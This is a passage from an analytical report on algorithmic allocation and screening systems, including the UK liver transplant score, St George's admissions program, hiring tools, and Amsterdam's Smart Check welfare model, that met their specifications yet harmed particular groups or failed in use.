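The older patient gets the liver, although the younger one would gain more than twice as many years. Narayanan and colleagues point out that predicted survival with a transplant is about four and a half years for most groups of patients. The score therefore ranks people mainly by how soon they would die without a transplant, which is close to the principle the NHS had decided against.

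This has a reasonable defence, since the 30-year-old in the example can more safely wait for another liver, and if one arrives in time, both patients live. The strength of that defence depends on whether young patients survive on the list as long as the model predicts. PSC Support's *NLOS Review* (2025), a joint statement by seven patient organisations, quotes a finding by Attia and others that the score favours some older patients who are not ill enough to join the list over many younger patients with very severe disease. It is hard to justify that by saying the young can wait. The BBC's *Young people wait four times longer for liver transplants* reported that younger patients were waiting an average of 156 days longer than patients over 60.

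The score also disadvantaged patients with cancer. Attia, Rowe and colleagues, in *Implausible algorithm output in UK liver transplantation allocation scheme* (2023), took simulated patients with chronic liver disease and added liver cancer to their records. This lowered their chance of an offer, because the model predicted that cancer would help them live longer without a transplant. In the scheme's first three years, cancer patients rarely received livers through the score, and they were 58% more likely than patients with chronic liver disease alone to leave the list because they had died or deteriorated. Narayanan and colleagues suggest that this happened because the scheme used separate models, built from different groups of people, for patients with and without cancer. The cancer problem looks like an error in prediction, Ŷ − Y, which better modelling could fix, whereas the age problem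 is a gap between Y and Y\* that would remain even if the five-year prediction were perfect.

The number of lives the scheme has saved is less certain than either side suggests. The patient organisations accept that fewer people have died waiting, and NHS Blood and Transplant told the BBC that the system was saving lives. But its *National Liver Offering Scheme Ninety Month Review* reports that 10% to 11% of patients who joined the list before the change died or became too ill to stay on it within a year, compared with 6% to 12% afterwards, depending on the year. The pandemic disrupted some of those years, and the move from regional to national offers happened at the same time as the new score, so the figures can't isolate the score's effect.

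NHS Blood and Transplant updated the score's estimates in October 2022. In May 2023 it removed the effect of whether the patient was in hospital, and it then commissioned a wider review. *NLOS: Our Response to the Review*, by PSC Support, a charity for people with a bile duct disease, describes the draft report's main recommendations of September 2025. The draft recommended a simpler score based on need, with measures such as quality of life, and said age should no longer be used as an unadjusted factor. It also recommended an appeals process. Narayanan and colleagues had noted that patients could not appeal and doctors could not override the score, although transplant centres still chose who got livers from donors whose hearts had stopped. Those livers made up about a quarter of transplants in the scheme's first seven and a half years.

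The review was complete by December 2025. Manas (2025), in *Medical Director Bulletin*, announced that implementation would begin under Ian Rowe, who co-wrote the 2023 letter about cancer patients, and the statistician Lisa Mumford. In July 2026, NHS Blood and Transplant's website still described the benefit score as the method in use. The scheme passes the specification test on age, since it ranked people by five-year benefit as its designers intended. It does not yet pass the deployer test, because its operator has decided to change it substantially but has neither withdrawn it nor called it a failure.

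### When a proxy is good enough

Defenders of these systems can correctly reply that every measure is a proxy. Laboratory results depend on somebody ordering the test, and a doctor's impression depends on what the patient mentions in a short appointment. Without proxies, a hospital would have to allocate places at random.

But proxies differ in whom their errors harm. A proxy is tolerable if its error in measuring Y\* has little to do with the ways the people being ranked differ in circumstance. Random error in a blood test will deprive some patients of a place, but nobody can predict which kind of patient will lose out. The three measures here predictably harmed particular groups. Using cost harmed people with poor access to care, using a fixed location harmed staff who moved between units, and using a five-year limit harmed the young. A patient group warned about the five-year limit in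 2015, three years before the liver scheme began. All three measures were poor guides from the start, so these failures did not depend on Goodhart's law, the tendency of a measure to become less useful once people aim at it.

Ordinary checks can miss the problem. *Representational Veracity in Data Science Health Research* argues that cost, which is reliable and well measured, would have passed a conventional validity check. *A bias evaluation checklist for predictive models and its pilot application* includes the question of whether the prediction target is an appropriate proxy for patients' outcomes or needs. The question is sensible, but a hospital could have answered yes in good faith, because sicker patients do cost more on average. A more useful check is whether people with the same score are equally ill by a second measure, tested separately for groups whose access to care differs.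 The hospital that Obermeyer and colleagues studied already had the records to do this.

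## Hiring and selection: tools that reproduced past choices

Employers and universities also rank people by how well they would do if chosen, which can't be observed. In one way their records are worse than a hospital's, because nobody finds out how a rejected applicant would have performed. But past selectors' decisions exist for every applicant, including those they rejected. This makes it tempting to use those decisions as a proxy and specify that the tool should agree with them.

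### St George's Hospital Medical School

In the 1970s, St George's, a medical school in London, rejected about three quarters of its applicants on their written forms alone. About 70% of those it interviewed got an offer, so most of the selection happened when staff read the forms. Geoffrey Franglen, the vice-dean, was one of those readers. According to IEEE Spectrum's *Untold History of AI*, he studied how he and his colleagues chose and then wrote a program to mimic them. He wanted to save time and hoped a program would treat applicants more consistently.

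Franglen finished the program in 1979, and that year both the program and the staff graded the applicants. *A Blot on the Profession* (Lowry and Macpherson, 1988), an editorial in the British Medical Journal, reports that the program's gradings eventually correlated 90–95% with the selection panel's. IEEE Spectrum describes the same figure as the share of cases where the two agreed, a different measure, but the match was close on either reading. By 1982 the program did the entire first round of selection.

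The application form didn't ask about race, so the program inferred it from surname and place of birth. Lower scores were better. A non-European name could add 15 points to an applicant's score, and being a woman added three on average. Joe Collier, a senior lecturer at the school, saw the effect in November 1986 when he passed an administrator entering applications. In *A racist episode*, Collier (2020) recalls asking the administrator to change one applicant's details. The applicant scored 19 as a white man and 37 as a non-white woman, a difference equal to the two penalties combined. The administrator told Collier that the man would get an interview and the woman would not.

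Collier and a colleague, Aggrey Burke, reported the program to the Commission for Racial Equality, the public body that investigated racial discrimination in Britain. The commission found the school guilty of racial and sexual discrimination. Each year, as many as 60 of its 2,000 applicants may have missed an interview purely because of their sex or racial origin.

### Why high agreement did not help

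Franglen's program is one of the clearest cases of software meeting its specification, because the school chose a standard, measured the program against it and got a good result before relying on the program. The domain assumption that the panel's decisions were sound was false. As Lowry and Macpherson stress, the program only passed on the panel's prejudice.

Administrators could hardly have detected the discrimination from the agreement figure. Suppose the figure was the share of interview decisions on which the program and the panel agreed, and Franglen had removed both penalties. If the number of interviews stayed the same, up to 60 applicants would have gained interviews and up to 60 others would have lost them. That is at most 120 changed decisions in 2,000, or 6%, so a program that agreed with the panel 95% of the time would still have agreed at least 89% of the time without the penalties.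 An administrator comparing these fairly similar figures would have preferred the discriminatory version.

Tuning made this worse because Franglen modified the program until it closely matched the panel. Any change that reproduced one of the panel's prejudices therefore counted as an improvement. A developer could add a penalty for foreign names because it improved the match, without holding any view about them.

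The evidence that the school judged the program a failure is weaker. Collier writes that a senior committee reviewed the program before the school formally adopted it and saw nothing wrong, and that a junior administrator who raised concerns in 1984 was told to keep them confidential. IEEE Spectrum describes an internal review some years after the program came into use, in which Franglen assured colleagues that the rules came from earlier admissions data and would make little difference. Collier says the program was used for four years, so its use ended around the time of his complaint. The school then cooperated with the commission, tried to contact people who might have suffered, and offered places to three of them. So it accepted that the result was wrong, but only after two of its own lecturers had gone to an outside body.

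### Amazon's experimental tool

Amazon's recruiting tool is much better known than Franglen's program, but it is a poorer example. Most of what the public knows about it comes from *Amazon scraps secret AI recruiting tool that showed bias against women* (Dastin, 2018), a Reuters report based on five anonymous sources familiar with the project. In 2014 Amazon began building software to rate job applicants from one to five stars. A team in Edinburgh, which grew to about a dozen people, created 500 models for particular jobs and places and taught them to recognise about 50,000 terms from past résumés. The training résumés had been sent to Amazon over ten years, mostly by men.

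By 2015 Amazon had realised that the ratings for technical jobs favoured men. The models marked down résumés with the word "women's", as in "women's chess club captain", and graduates of two women's colleges. They gave little weight to common programming skills and more to verbs that men used more often, such as "executed" and "captured". The engineers made the models treat the terms they had found as neutral, but couldn't be sure that the models wouldn't discriminate in other ways. Amazon disbanded the team by early 2017.

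Rachel Goodman, a lawyer at the American Civil Liberties Union, argues in *Why Amazon’s Automated Hiring Tool Discriminated Against Women* that software which looks for résumés like those in its training data is virtually guaranteed to reproduce the existing workforce. Her explanation is plausible, but Reuters did not report exactly what the models had to predict. A surplus of men in the data would be enough to produce the bias if the models scored similarity to past applicants. If they instead predicted whom Amazon had hired, the bias would also depend on how its recruiters had chosen.

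The tool fails the specification test on either account. Dastin's sources said that Amazon shut the project down because the tool often recommended unqualified people for all kinds of jobs and returned results "almost at random". A tool that can't pick out qualified applicants has failed at the task its developers set, which was to find the best five résumés in a hundred. Its ratings could still have been consistently lower for women, even if they were close to random with respect to skill.

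According to the same sources, recruiters looked at the tool's recommendations but never relied solely on them. Amazon said that its recruiters never used the tool "to evaluate candidates", but did not dispute that they had looked at the recommendations. So the tool influenced some recruiters to an unknown degree, and nothing in the report supports the common belief that it rejected women automatically. Amazon judged the tool a failure, since executives lost hope in the project, but it kept a much reduced version for chores such as removing duplicate profiles.

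### HireVue drops facial analysis

The American company HireVue sells software that records applicants answering set questions on video. The software can also score the answers, and about a fifth of HireVue's customers used this option in early 2021. According to Zuloaga (2021), in *Industry leadership*, the scoring models are meant to link an interview to how the applicant would perform in the job. The specification was therefore to predict performance, and it did not require the scores to agree with earlier recruiters.

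Some of these models analysed facial expressions. In 2019 the non-profit Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC) complained to the Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer protection agency, that the tools were unproven, invasive and prone to bias (EPIC, 2021). HireVue removed the facial component from new assessments in March 2020 and announced the change in January 2021 (Maurer, 2021).

HireVue's figures suggest that it lost very little by dropping facial analysis. Lindsey Zuloaga, its chief data scientist, said that nonverbal data usually contributed about 0.25% of a model's predictive power, and 4% for jobs with a lot of customer contact (Kahn, 2021, *HireVue drops facial monitoring amid A.I. algorithm audit*). Kevin Parker, the chief executive, said that with people worried about bias "it wasn't worth the incremental value". In its official statement, the company put more weight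 on a technical reason, saying that better language analysis had left the video images with nothing significant to add (HireVue, 2021).

Both reasons can be true, and together they make this case different from St George's. HireVue decided that a small gain in accuracy did not justify the large amount of suspicion that facial analysis attracted. Nobody at the company said that the analysis had missed its target or that the target was wrong. If the gain had been 20%, HireVue might well have kept facial analysis despite the same objections. The case also fails the deployer test, because HireVue is a supplier and went on selling the rest of the assessment.

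### Promotions at Services Australia

Services Australia, the agency that pays most Australian benefits, ran into trouble with a selection process that did not obviously copy past choices. In December 2020 it advertised jobs at two grades and received about 18,000 applications. Staff panels would have needed a great deal of time to sift and interview so many people, so the agency hired a recruitment firm and tried a fully online process. According to the Merit Protection Commissioner's *Annual Report 2021–22* (2022), applicants faced a series of psychometric tests, questionnaires and self-recorded video answers, some of which software assessed. They had to reach a benchmark at each step to continue, and the rating on the last step alone decided whether they entered a "merit pool" of people the agency could promote.

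From August 2021 the agency promoted 747 existing public servants from the pools. Australian public servants who miss a promotion at these grades can ask the Merit Protection Commissioner, an independent official, for a review. A committee of three then compares the applicant with the person who got the job, using references, written statements and sometimes interviews. Its decision binds the agency, so the committee can override the agency's choice.

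The committees overturned far more of these promotions than usual:

| Promotion decisions | Reviewed | Overturned | Share overturned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Services Australia's online round | 115 | 11 | 9.6% |
| All other reviews in 2021–22 | 154 | 1 | 0.6% |
| All reviews in 2024–25 | 355 | 11 | 3.1% |

The last row comes from the Australian Public Service Commission's *Merit in the APS*. The Merit Protection Commissioner concluded that Services Australia's process had not always picked the applicants with the most merit. The agency reviewed its recruitment and changed its plans for later rounds.

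Before anyone complained, the Public Service Act already required promotions to rest on a comparison between candidates' work-related qualities and those the job genuinely needs. The online process had a narrower specification, which was to pass whoever reached the benchmarks. The commissioner's account gives no sign that the software departed from this specification, but it also contains no measurements of the tests, so the case only provisionally meets this report's criterion that the AI met its specification.

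The size of the problem is also uncertain. The 115 reviewed promotions were not a random sample of the 747, and people from outside the public service had no right to a review. Some reversals may also have resulted from the use of pools. Everyone in a pool counts as equally suitable, but a review committee has to decide which of two people is better, so it could overturn a promotion even if the tests had sorted people correctly. The Australian Public Service Commission has since noted that the review system dated from a time when ranked lists were common, and that committees could not consider whether a selection process was flawed. The government has amended the rules.

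Afterwards the Merit Protection Commissioner's office published *Guidance material for using AI-assisted and automated technologies in public sector recruitment* (2022) for other agencies. It reports that 15 of 66 agencies had used such tools in the previous year. Most of those that had stopped gave "tools not working as intended" as the main reason, which could mean either a broken tool or a working tool with the wrong aim. The guidance suggests running a new tool alongside the old process to see whether its results are reliable. That is sensible advice for Services Australia, where the old process was probably better, but St George's made the same kind of comparison in 1979 and rated a discriminatory program well.

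### Lawsuits and language models

More recently, two lawsuits have been brought against suppliers of hiring software, but neither shows that an employer changed its mind about a tool or withdrew it. DeRose (2026) describes a federal lawsuit alleging that screening tools from Workday, a supplier of personnel software, disproportionately passed over older applicants and other protected groups. Workday replied that its tools do not make the final decisions and do not disadvantage those groups. *Job seekers are suing an AI hiring tool used by Microsoft* (Kulp, 2026) reports that job seekers sued another supplier, Eightfold, in January 2026 for allegedly compiling secret reports on them. Eightfold disputes the claims. Employers have little reason to announce that they have stopped using a screening tool, and some reason not to, so withdrawals in private hiring are probably harder to find than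 withdrawals by governments.

Employers can now also use general-purpose language models to read résumés. These models learned from an enormous amount of human writing rather than by copying one employer's panel, and researchers test whether they treat applicants differently based on their names. Built In, a technology jobs site, cites a 2024 University of Washington study in which three models preferred white-associated names 85% of the time and Black-associated names 9% of the time.

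Newer results look different. *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* (2026) tested fourteen models on more than 24,000 pairs of applications each. OpenAI's 2023 model favoured white applicants by 2.12 percentage points, its 2024 model favoured Black applicants by 0.61 points, and its 2026 model showed no gap. On gender, the 2023 model favoured men by 1.92 points, while models from 2024 onwards either favoured women or showed no difference. The percentages from the two studies measure different things and can't be compared directly, but the change of direction within the second study is hard to attribute to its method.

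A company could write and test its screening instructions once, then have the direction of the bias reverse when its supplier replaced the model. Test results also depend on how researchers design the test, and *The Audit Decides the Verdict* (2026) argues that these choices can affect the outcome about as much as the applicants' demographic group does. To learn how its own screening behaves, an employer therefore needs to test its own instructions on its own kind of applicants, and repeat the test after each change of model.

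### Is a copy any worse than the original?

Defenders of tools like Franglen's have a good reply. If the program only did what the panel had been doing, then abolishing it and going back to the panel would have helped nobody. St George's even had more students with non-European names than some of its rivals, 12% compared with 5% at Westminster Medical School. (As Lowry and Macpherson point out, such figures mean little unless we know how many people with those names applied.)

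The reply is roughly right about the number of people harmed, at least within one institution. Suppose one of four assessors takes 20 points off every applicant with a foreign name and the other three take off nothing. A program fitted to their average would take 5 points off every such applicant. Now suppose 20 of these applicants have true scores spread evenly over the 20 points above the pass mark. If each form goes to one assessor at random, the prejudiced assessor will get five of them on average and fail them all. The program would also fail five, the ones within 5 points of the pass mark.

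The program changes which applicants fail. Human assessors put all 20 at moderate risk, and someone who fails can apply again next year and probably meet a fairer reader, whereas the program fails the same five every time they apply and the other 15 are safe. Consistency was one of Franglen's aims, and he would have achieved it. Whether the program is better or worse than the panel overall depends on how many applicants are near the pass mark. There may be many in a competitive selection, and then the program would do more damage.

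How widely a tool is used makes a bigger difference. An applicant whom Franglen's program rejected could still apply to another medical school, where the readers would have different prejudices. That protection weakens if every employer buys the same tool. If four employers each reject half of their applicants independently, someone who applies to all four has a one in sixteen chance of being rejected by every one. If all four use one tool with the same settings, the chance is one in two.

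Stanford researchers studied 4 million applications from 3.4 million people to 156 employers and found substantial racial disparities in the screening, according to Teachout (2026), *Study Finds Extensive Racial Bias by AI Hiring Tools*. The screening tools came from one supplier, pymetrics, whose role is also covered in Lichtenberg (2026), *Largest study of AI hiring algorithms to date finds ‘clear racial disparities’*. Of the people who applied for four jobs, 10% were screened out of all four. Stanford HAI's *AI hiring tools can yield racial bias and systemic rejection* explains that such total rejection was more common than it would be if the decisions were independent. In an earlier experiment, in which researchers sent 83,000 applications to 108 large American companies, total rejection was no more common than independence would predict.

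The comparison is suggestive but imperfect. The earlier researchers sent invented applications that they had made broadly comparable, whereas real applicants differ a lot. A weak applicant will tend to be rejected everywhere, even if every employer has its own human readers, and this may explain some of the extra rejection in the Stanford data. The racial disparities are more worrying because differences between individuals do not explain them so easily.

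Bias can be much easier to detect in a tool than in the people it copies. Collier changed two entries on a screen and saw the score almost double, and the commission could find the penalties in the program. Bias in human selectors was far harder to catch. *Beyond unconscious bias* (Sanders, Raju and Emmanuel, 2025) describes how two doctors, Esmail and Everington, sent matched pairs of invented CVs for 23 hospital jobs in the early 1990s, one with an Asian name and one with an English name. For 11 jobs neither applicant was shortlisted, for six both were, and for the other six only the applicant with the English name was. If names made no difference, all six of those split decisions would go the same way only about 3% of the time. The police arrested both doctors for making false applications.

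But a visible rule only helps if somebody reads it and is free to object. Staff at St George's could have read Franglen's rules at any time for years. The commission criticised the staff because many did not know what the program contained and those who did know failed to report it. When Collier asked the dean how the school chose its students, the dean said Collier would not understand the computer program.

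## A welfare model that passed its fairness test and failed in use

St George's judged its program by how closely it agreed with the selection panel, a measure that could not reveal discrimination. Officials in Amsterdam were much more careful with Smart Check, a model for screening welfare applications. They tested it for bias, corrected what they found and tested it again before using it on real applicants, but they still abandoned it within months.

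In Amsterdam, a caseworker checks each welfare application for irregularities and can pass it to an investigator. Investigators can ask for bank records, summon applicants and visit their homes, and the investigation may delay payments. More than half of these investigations find no wrongdoing, according to figures from Harry Bodaar, a city policy adviser, in the Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam’s High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025). Smart Check was meant to take over the caseworker's first screening.

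Much of the evidence comes from *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm*, an analysis by the non-profit newsroom Lighthouse Reports. The city gave the journalists its code and several versions of the model. Data protection law barred it from sharing applicants' records, so city staff ran the journalists' tests and sent back totals. They could not fully reproduce some of their own earlier results, so small differences in the figures deserve little weight.

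### What the city wanted and what it built

The city's documents set four aims for Smart Check: fewer investigations, a larger share of faulty applications among those investigated, no bias against vulnerable groups, and better performance than caseworkers. People who receive too much welfare have to pay it back, and Trouw's *Amsterdam Wanted To Use AI To Make Social Assistance Fairer* (2025) reports that the city mainly wanted to keep them out of debt. The city projected in one document that the model would spare up to 125 people from debt collection and save €2.4 million a year.

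The developers chose an explainable boosting machine, a model that calculates a separate contribution from each piece of information and adds them up, so staff can see what raised a score. Smart Check used 15 pieces of information, or *features*, including the applicant's assets, earlier applications for benefits and the number of addresses on file. The developers left out gender, nationality and age, and tried to avoid stand-ins for them such as postcodes. An application that scored above 0.56 went forward for investigation.

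The developers trained the model on 3,400 past investigations, in which city staff had in effect decided whether each case was "investigation-worthy". This label was a fairly loose proxy for wrongdoing, and the city admitted that its labelling was open to subjective interpretation. More than half of the training cases carried the label, although by Bodaar's figures more than half of investigations into applications found no wrongdoing. Either staff could call a case investigation-worthy when nothing was wrong, or the training cases were unusual. If staff had been quicker to suspect foreigners, the model could also have learned that bias from the features that remained.

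### One model, biased in opposite directions

The city wanted the model to work equally well for different groups, but there are several ways to measure that. The published figures for the first version make it possible to work out what happened to each 1,000 applicants with and without Dutch nationality:

| Per 1,000 applicants | Non-Dutch | Dutch |
|---|---|---|
| Worth investigating | 597 | 470 |
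| of whom flagged (rightly) | 354 | 209 |
| Not worth investigating | 403 | 530 |
| of whom flagged (wrongly) | 177 | 137 |

Each measure of fairness divides some of these numbers by others:

| Measure | Calculation | Non-Dutch | Dutch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share flagged | All flagged ÷ everyone in the group | 53.04% | 34.58% |
| False positive share | Wrongly flagged ÷ everyone in the group | 17.68% | 13.70% |
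| False positive rate | Wrongly flagged ÷ those not worth investigating | 43.88% | 25.86% |
| False discovery rate | Wrongly flagged ÷ all flagged | 33.33% | 39.60% |

A model satisfies *statistical parity* if it flags the same share of each group. By that measure and the next two, Smart Check was biased against non-Dutch applicants. By the false discovery rate (100% minus precision), the same decisions were biased against Dutch applicants, because a flag on a Dutch applicant was more likely to be a mistake.

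The city chose to equalise the false positive share. It reasoned that a needless investigation harms the person investigated, so every group should bear an equal part of that burden. It rejected the false discovery rate as too concerned with the model's efficiency. The false positive share is also easier to calculate than the false positive rate, because staff need to check only the applications that the model flags. For the false positive rate, they would also have to check the applications it doesn't flag.

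But an equal false positive share does not give honest applicants equal treatment. If the developers had brought the non-Dutch share down to the Dutch 13.7%, the model would have passed the city's test. Only 403 in 1,000 non-Dutch applicants were not worth investigating, so 137 wrongly flagged people would be 34% of them, compared with 26% for Dutch applicants. A non-Dutch applicant who had filled in everything correctly would still run a higher risk of being flagged than a Dutch applicant who had done the same.

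A developer can narrow several fairness gaps at once but can't close them all if the groups really differ in how often they need investigating. Lighthouse Reports goes too far in writing that, when groups differ in this way, reducing bias in the false positive rate will invariably increase it in the false discovery rate, statistical parity or both. If the model had flagged 346 in 1,000 non-Dutch applicants, 209 rightly and 137 wrongly, as it did for Dutch applicants, the gaps in the share flagged and the false discovery rate would have disappeared, and the gap in the false positive rate would have shrunk from 18 percentage points to 8. That last gap would have remained because the two groups contain different proportions of people with nothing to find. The model would also have caught only 35% of the non-Dutch applicants who needed investigating, down from 59%.

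All of these calculations also depend on the labels being correct. Suppose staff had unfairly labelled one in ten of the non-Dutch applicants whom the model "rightly" flagged. Moving those 35 people into the wrongly flagged group would raise the non-Dutch false discovery rate to 40%, the same as the Dutch rate. That would remove the apparent bias against Dutch applicants and increase the bias against non-Dutch applicants on the city's own measure.

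### How the developers corrected the bias

In a trial before the pilot, the city ran the model on applications from April 2021 to March 2022. Experts then re-examined the applications it flagged, without consequences for the applicants. Non-Dutch applicants were about 30% more likely than Dutch ones to be wrongly flagged. People with a non-Western nationality were almost twice as likely to be wrongly flagged as those with a Western one, and men were 14% more likely than women.

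The city also checked its caseworkers for bias, which organisations rarely do before they automate a job. The caseworkers erred in the opposite direction from the model, wrongly flagging Dutch nationals and women more often. So the model had not simply copied their bias, at least not in a way that showed in these totals.

To correct the model, the developers *reweighted* the training data, making some past cases count for more than others. The standard version of the method works like this:

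1. Sort the training cases into four groups, by nationality (Western or non-Western) and by label (worth investigating or not).
2. Work out how many cases each group would contain if nationality and label had nothing to do with each other.
3. Divide that number by the actual number. The result is the weight of every case in the group.
4. Train the model again, counting each case according to its weight.

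With 1,000 invented cases, half of them Western, the weights might come out as follows:

| Group | Actual cases | Weight | Weighted cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Western, worth investigating | 200 | 1.25 | 250 |
| Western, not worth investigating | 300 | 0.83 | 250 |
| Non-Western, worth investigating | 300 | 0.83 | 250 |
| Non-Western, not worth investigating | 200 | 1.25 | 250 |

Weighting changes the share of cases that carry the label from 60% to 50% for non-Western applicants and from 40% to 50% for Western ones. Amsterdam raised and lowered the weights of the same four groups in the same directions. The retrained model still did not have nationality as an input, but the new weights made it less likely to penalise a feature that mainly non-Western applicants shared.

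Reweighting removes the original difference from the training data, whatever its cause. Staff may have been prejudiced, or people who struggle with Dutch forms may make more mistakes on them.

The model now met the city's fairness measure, with almost the same false positive share for Western and non-Western applicants. In internal tests, it was 20% more accurate than caseworkers. In its *Researchworthiness* entry in the national Algorithm Register, the city stated that the model treated groups more equally than the existing process on almost all sensitive characteristics. Paul de Koning, who managed the pilot, told the journalists that the team could continue "because it was fair".

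However, the developers had adjusted only for nationality. The gap in the false discovery rate grew substantially. So did a gap the city had not looked for, because the adjustment made full-time parents, who were already more likely than everyone else to be wrongly flagged, even more so. Hans de Zwart, a digital rights advocate who advised the city informally, had warned of a similar problem in a letter. He argued that treating migrants fairly on average would not guarantee fairness to migrant women, or to migrant women in particular postcodes, and that such biases would be hard to detect.

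A researcher at the Dutch statistics office, CBS, who had worked on fair algorithms in consultation with the city's executive, concluded in *Research into fair and explainable algorithms* that fairness formulas don't always work as intended and that much depends on the quality of the initial data. *Comprehensive Validation on Reweighting Samples for Bias Mitigation via AIF360* (2023) tested reweighting on two standard datasets, including one from COMPAS, and found that its effect varied with the type of model, the protected characteristic and the measure of bias. These findings suggest that success on one measure in one dataset was weak grounds for expecting it on another measure or dataset, though they don't show that reweighting was a mistake in Amsterdam.

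### The pilot

The pilot began in April 2023, according to the register and openresearch.amsterdam, the city's research platform. Lighthouse Reports dates it from June, and the Pulitzer Center gives March as the planned start. April is the most likely date, since it comes from the organisation that ran the pilot. The city put nearly 1,600 real applications through the model before the pilot ended that summer.

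Smart Check fell short on several of the city's aims. It led to more investigations instead of fewer, and the chance that an investigation would find something barely changed. The model's bias had also reversed. Women were now 22% more likely than men to be wrongly flagged, and Dutch nationals were more likely to be wrongly flagged than non-Dutch nationals. Caseworkers had shown the same pattern.

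According to the city's platform, openresearch.amsterdam, the final evaluation found that the model appeared to perform better than the old method and produced fewer false positives, while the analysis of bias was inconclusive. The finding on false positives contradicts Lighthouse Reports' account, because more investigations with the same success rate must mean more people investigated for nothing. That account is more convincing because it is based on the pilot's totals and its explanation fits how the model was trained.

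On bias, though, the pilot may have been inconclusive. Suppose the model wrongly flagged 11% of 800 women and 9% of 800 men, a rate 22% higher for women. If it treated men and women alike, a gap at least that large would still appear by chance nearly one time in five. With twice as many wrongly flagged people in each group, it would appear about one time in twenty. The pilot was large enough to reveal an extreme bias but too small to establish whether there was a moderate one.

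Comparing the model with caseworkers was also difficult. The Pulitzer Center describes a plan for a human to review each application alongside the model, but Lighthouse Reports writes that the model fully replaced the old screening during the pilot, so the city could no longer compare the biases of the two. The register describes an employee checking the applications that the model had flagged, which is a useful safeguard but not an independent screening. If staff did not separately screen the same applications, the city could compare the model only with caseworkers' results from another period.

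In late November 2023 Rutger Groot Wassink, the alderman for social affairs, told the city council that he was stopping the pilot. (*The Limits of Ethical AI*, an overview by Lighthouse Reports, dates the end of the project a year later, which conflicts with Lighthouse's own more detailed account.) He had required the city to be certain it could prevent unintended discrimination, and it could not be. De Koning's team wanted roughly another 12 months to improve the model. The council sided with the alderman the following April. The city estimated the cost at about €500,000, plus €35,000 for the consultants Deloitte.

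Smart Check's deployer therefore clearly judged it a failure, but the system only partly met its specification. It met the city's fairness target before launch, then missed the targets for investigations and bias in use. The failure lay in a domain assumption, that the applicants of 2023 would resemble the cases the city had used to build and test the model.

### Why the threshold stopped working

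More than half of the training cases were labeled investigation-worthy, whereas caseworkers had flagged only about 7% of the real applicants they screened.

Take a model that catches 70% of the cases worth investigating and wrongly flags 30% of the rest. These error rates are invented, but the two base rates are close to Amsterdam's:

| Per 1,000 applications | Base rate 50% | Base rate 7% |
|---|---|---|
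| Worth investigating | 500 | 70 |
| Flagged rightly | 350 | 49 |
| Flagged wrongly | 150 | 279 |
| All flagged | 500 | 328 |
| Precision | 70% | 15% |

Precision falls from 70% to about 15%, although the model's error rates are the same in both columns. The model was intended to reduce investigations, but it would send 328 applications to investigators, more than four times the about 70 that caseworkers had sent.

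The same shift changes what a score means. Suppose a score of 0.56 meant a 56% chance that a training case was worth investigating, which is odds of 0.56 to 0.44, or 1.27. A fall in the base rate from 50% to 7% multiplies those odds by 0.07/0.93, giving 0.096, a chance of about 9%. To flag only people with at least a 56% chance, the city would have needed a threshold of about 0.94.

Even a base rate of 7% may be too high, since it is the share of applications that caseworkers flagged, and more than half of investigations found no wrongdoing. Caseworkers will also have missed some faulty applications, so nobody knows the true rate. At a base rate of 3%, the model in the table would have a precision of only 7%.

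Lighthouse Reports concludes that the threshold was too low and that the city could easily have raised it. Raising it would have reduced the number of investigations, but the model would have missed more of the cases it was meant to find. A higher threshold would also not have fixed a related problem with the training data, which contained only cases that had been investigated. The model had therefore learned to separate strong suspicions from weak ones, but in the pilot it had to screen every applicant, including the many whom no caseworker would have suspected.

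The change in base rate is a poor explanation for the reversed bias, because if anything it should have pushed the other way. The model with a false positive share of 13.7% in both groups wrongly flagged 34% of honest non-Dutch applicants and 26% of honest Dutch ones. If those rates held and the base rate fell to 7% in both groups, it would wrongly flag about 32% of all non-Dutch applicants and 24% of all Dutch ones. That is a bias against non-Dutch applicants, and the pilot found the reverse. Chance may account for some of the change. The applicants may also have differed from earlier ones in ways the reweighting did not account for, but nobody has shown which explanation is right.

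### The objection to building it at all

Some of the people Smart Check would have screened wanted the city to drop it rather than improve it. Amsterdam's Participation Council was an advisory body of up to 15 welfare recipients and representatives of interest groups. City staff presented the model to the council in late 2021, and after two more meetings the council remained unconvinced. In March 2022, more than a year before the pilot, it advised the city to stop the project.

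According to openresearch.amsterdam, the council had three main concerns. It thought that treating characteristics such as year of birth as signs of fraud was discriminatory, and that processing so much personal data to find a small number of irregularities was disproportionate. It also objected to the city using algorithms on its residents without transparency or democratic control. The developers responded by removing age and some other variables, which partly addressed the first concern but left the other two largely unchanged.

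De Koning doubted that the whole council would ever have supported the project, because there was "too much emotion" about the benefits system. This gives the council's argument too little credit. The council's letter pointed out that only around 3% of applications were fraudulent, which is closely related to the fact that later made the threshold unworkable, although the council's conclusion was about rights rather than thresholds.

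The rest of the objection would apply even to a model with equal error rates for every group. De Zwart questioned whether a government may use data about people's past to judge behaviour that it can't predict. He suggested that the city instead build an algorithm to find people who were entitled to welfare but had not applied. Amnesty International has since taken a similar view, and wants a ban on governments' use of risk-profiling algorithms and for public bodies to stop using them now (van Trigt, 2026).

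The weakness of this position is that stopping Smart Check did not stop the screening, because caseworkers also look at personal information and decide whom to suspect. Anke van der Vliet, a long-standing member of the council, accepted that the existing process discriminated too and said the council had always said so. But the council's advice on Smart Check could only end the use of the algorithm.

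### Back to the caseworkers

Loek Berkers, a data scientist who had worked on Smart Check, criticized the decision to end it. "It's a bit like no decision," he told the journalists, because the city had gone back to a process that was also biased. The city's tests had found that caseworkers wrongly flagged women and Dutch nationals more often, and nobody had corrected for this bias. Jiahao Chen, an ethical-AI consultant, asked why people hold AI systems to a higher standard than human staff.

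Berkers is right that withdrawing the model did not make anybody's application safer from bias. But his argument would be stronger if the model had done better than the caseworkers in the pilot. It showed the same pattern of bias as they did, led to more investigations, and had about the same success rate. On those results, applicants lost very little when the city went back to caseworkers. The city lost the chance to learn whether a model with a sensible threshold would have done better. De Koning's request for another year was reasonable for that purpose, but it would have meant more testing on people who needed the money.

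It is less clear whether the city then did anything about its human screening. In Gemeente Amsterdam's *Afdoening motie 780 van het lid Veldhuyzen van de Lijst Ahmadi-Veldhuyzen*, a 2024 draft letter to the council, Groot Wassink wrote that the city could not fully prevent bias because everyone has biases, but he described some precautions, such as having a second person check each decision. The Pulitzer Center reported in 2025 that the city had promised a report on human bias in the welfare process but had postponed it several times.

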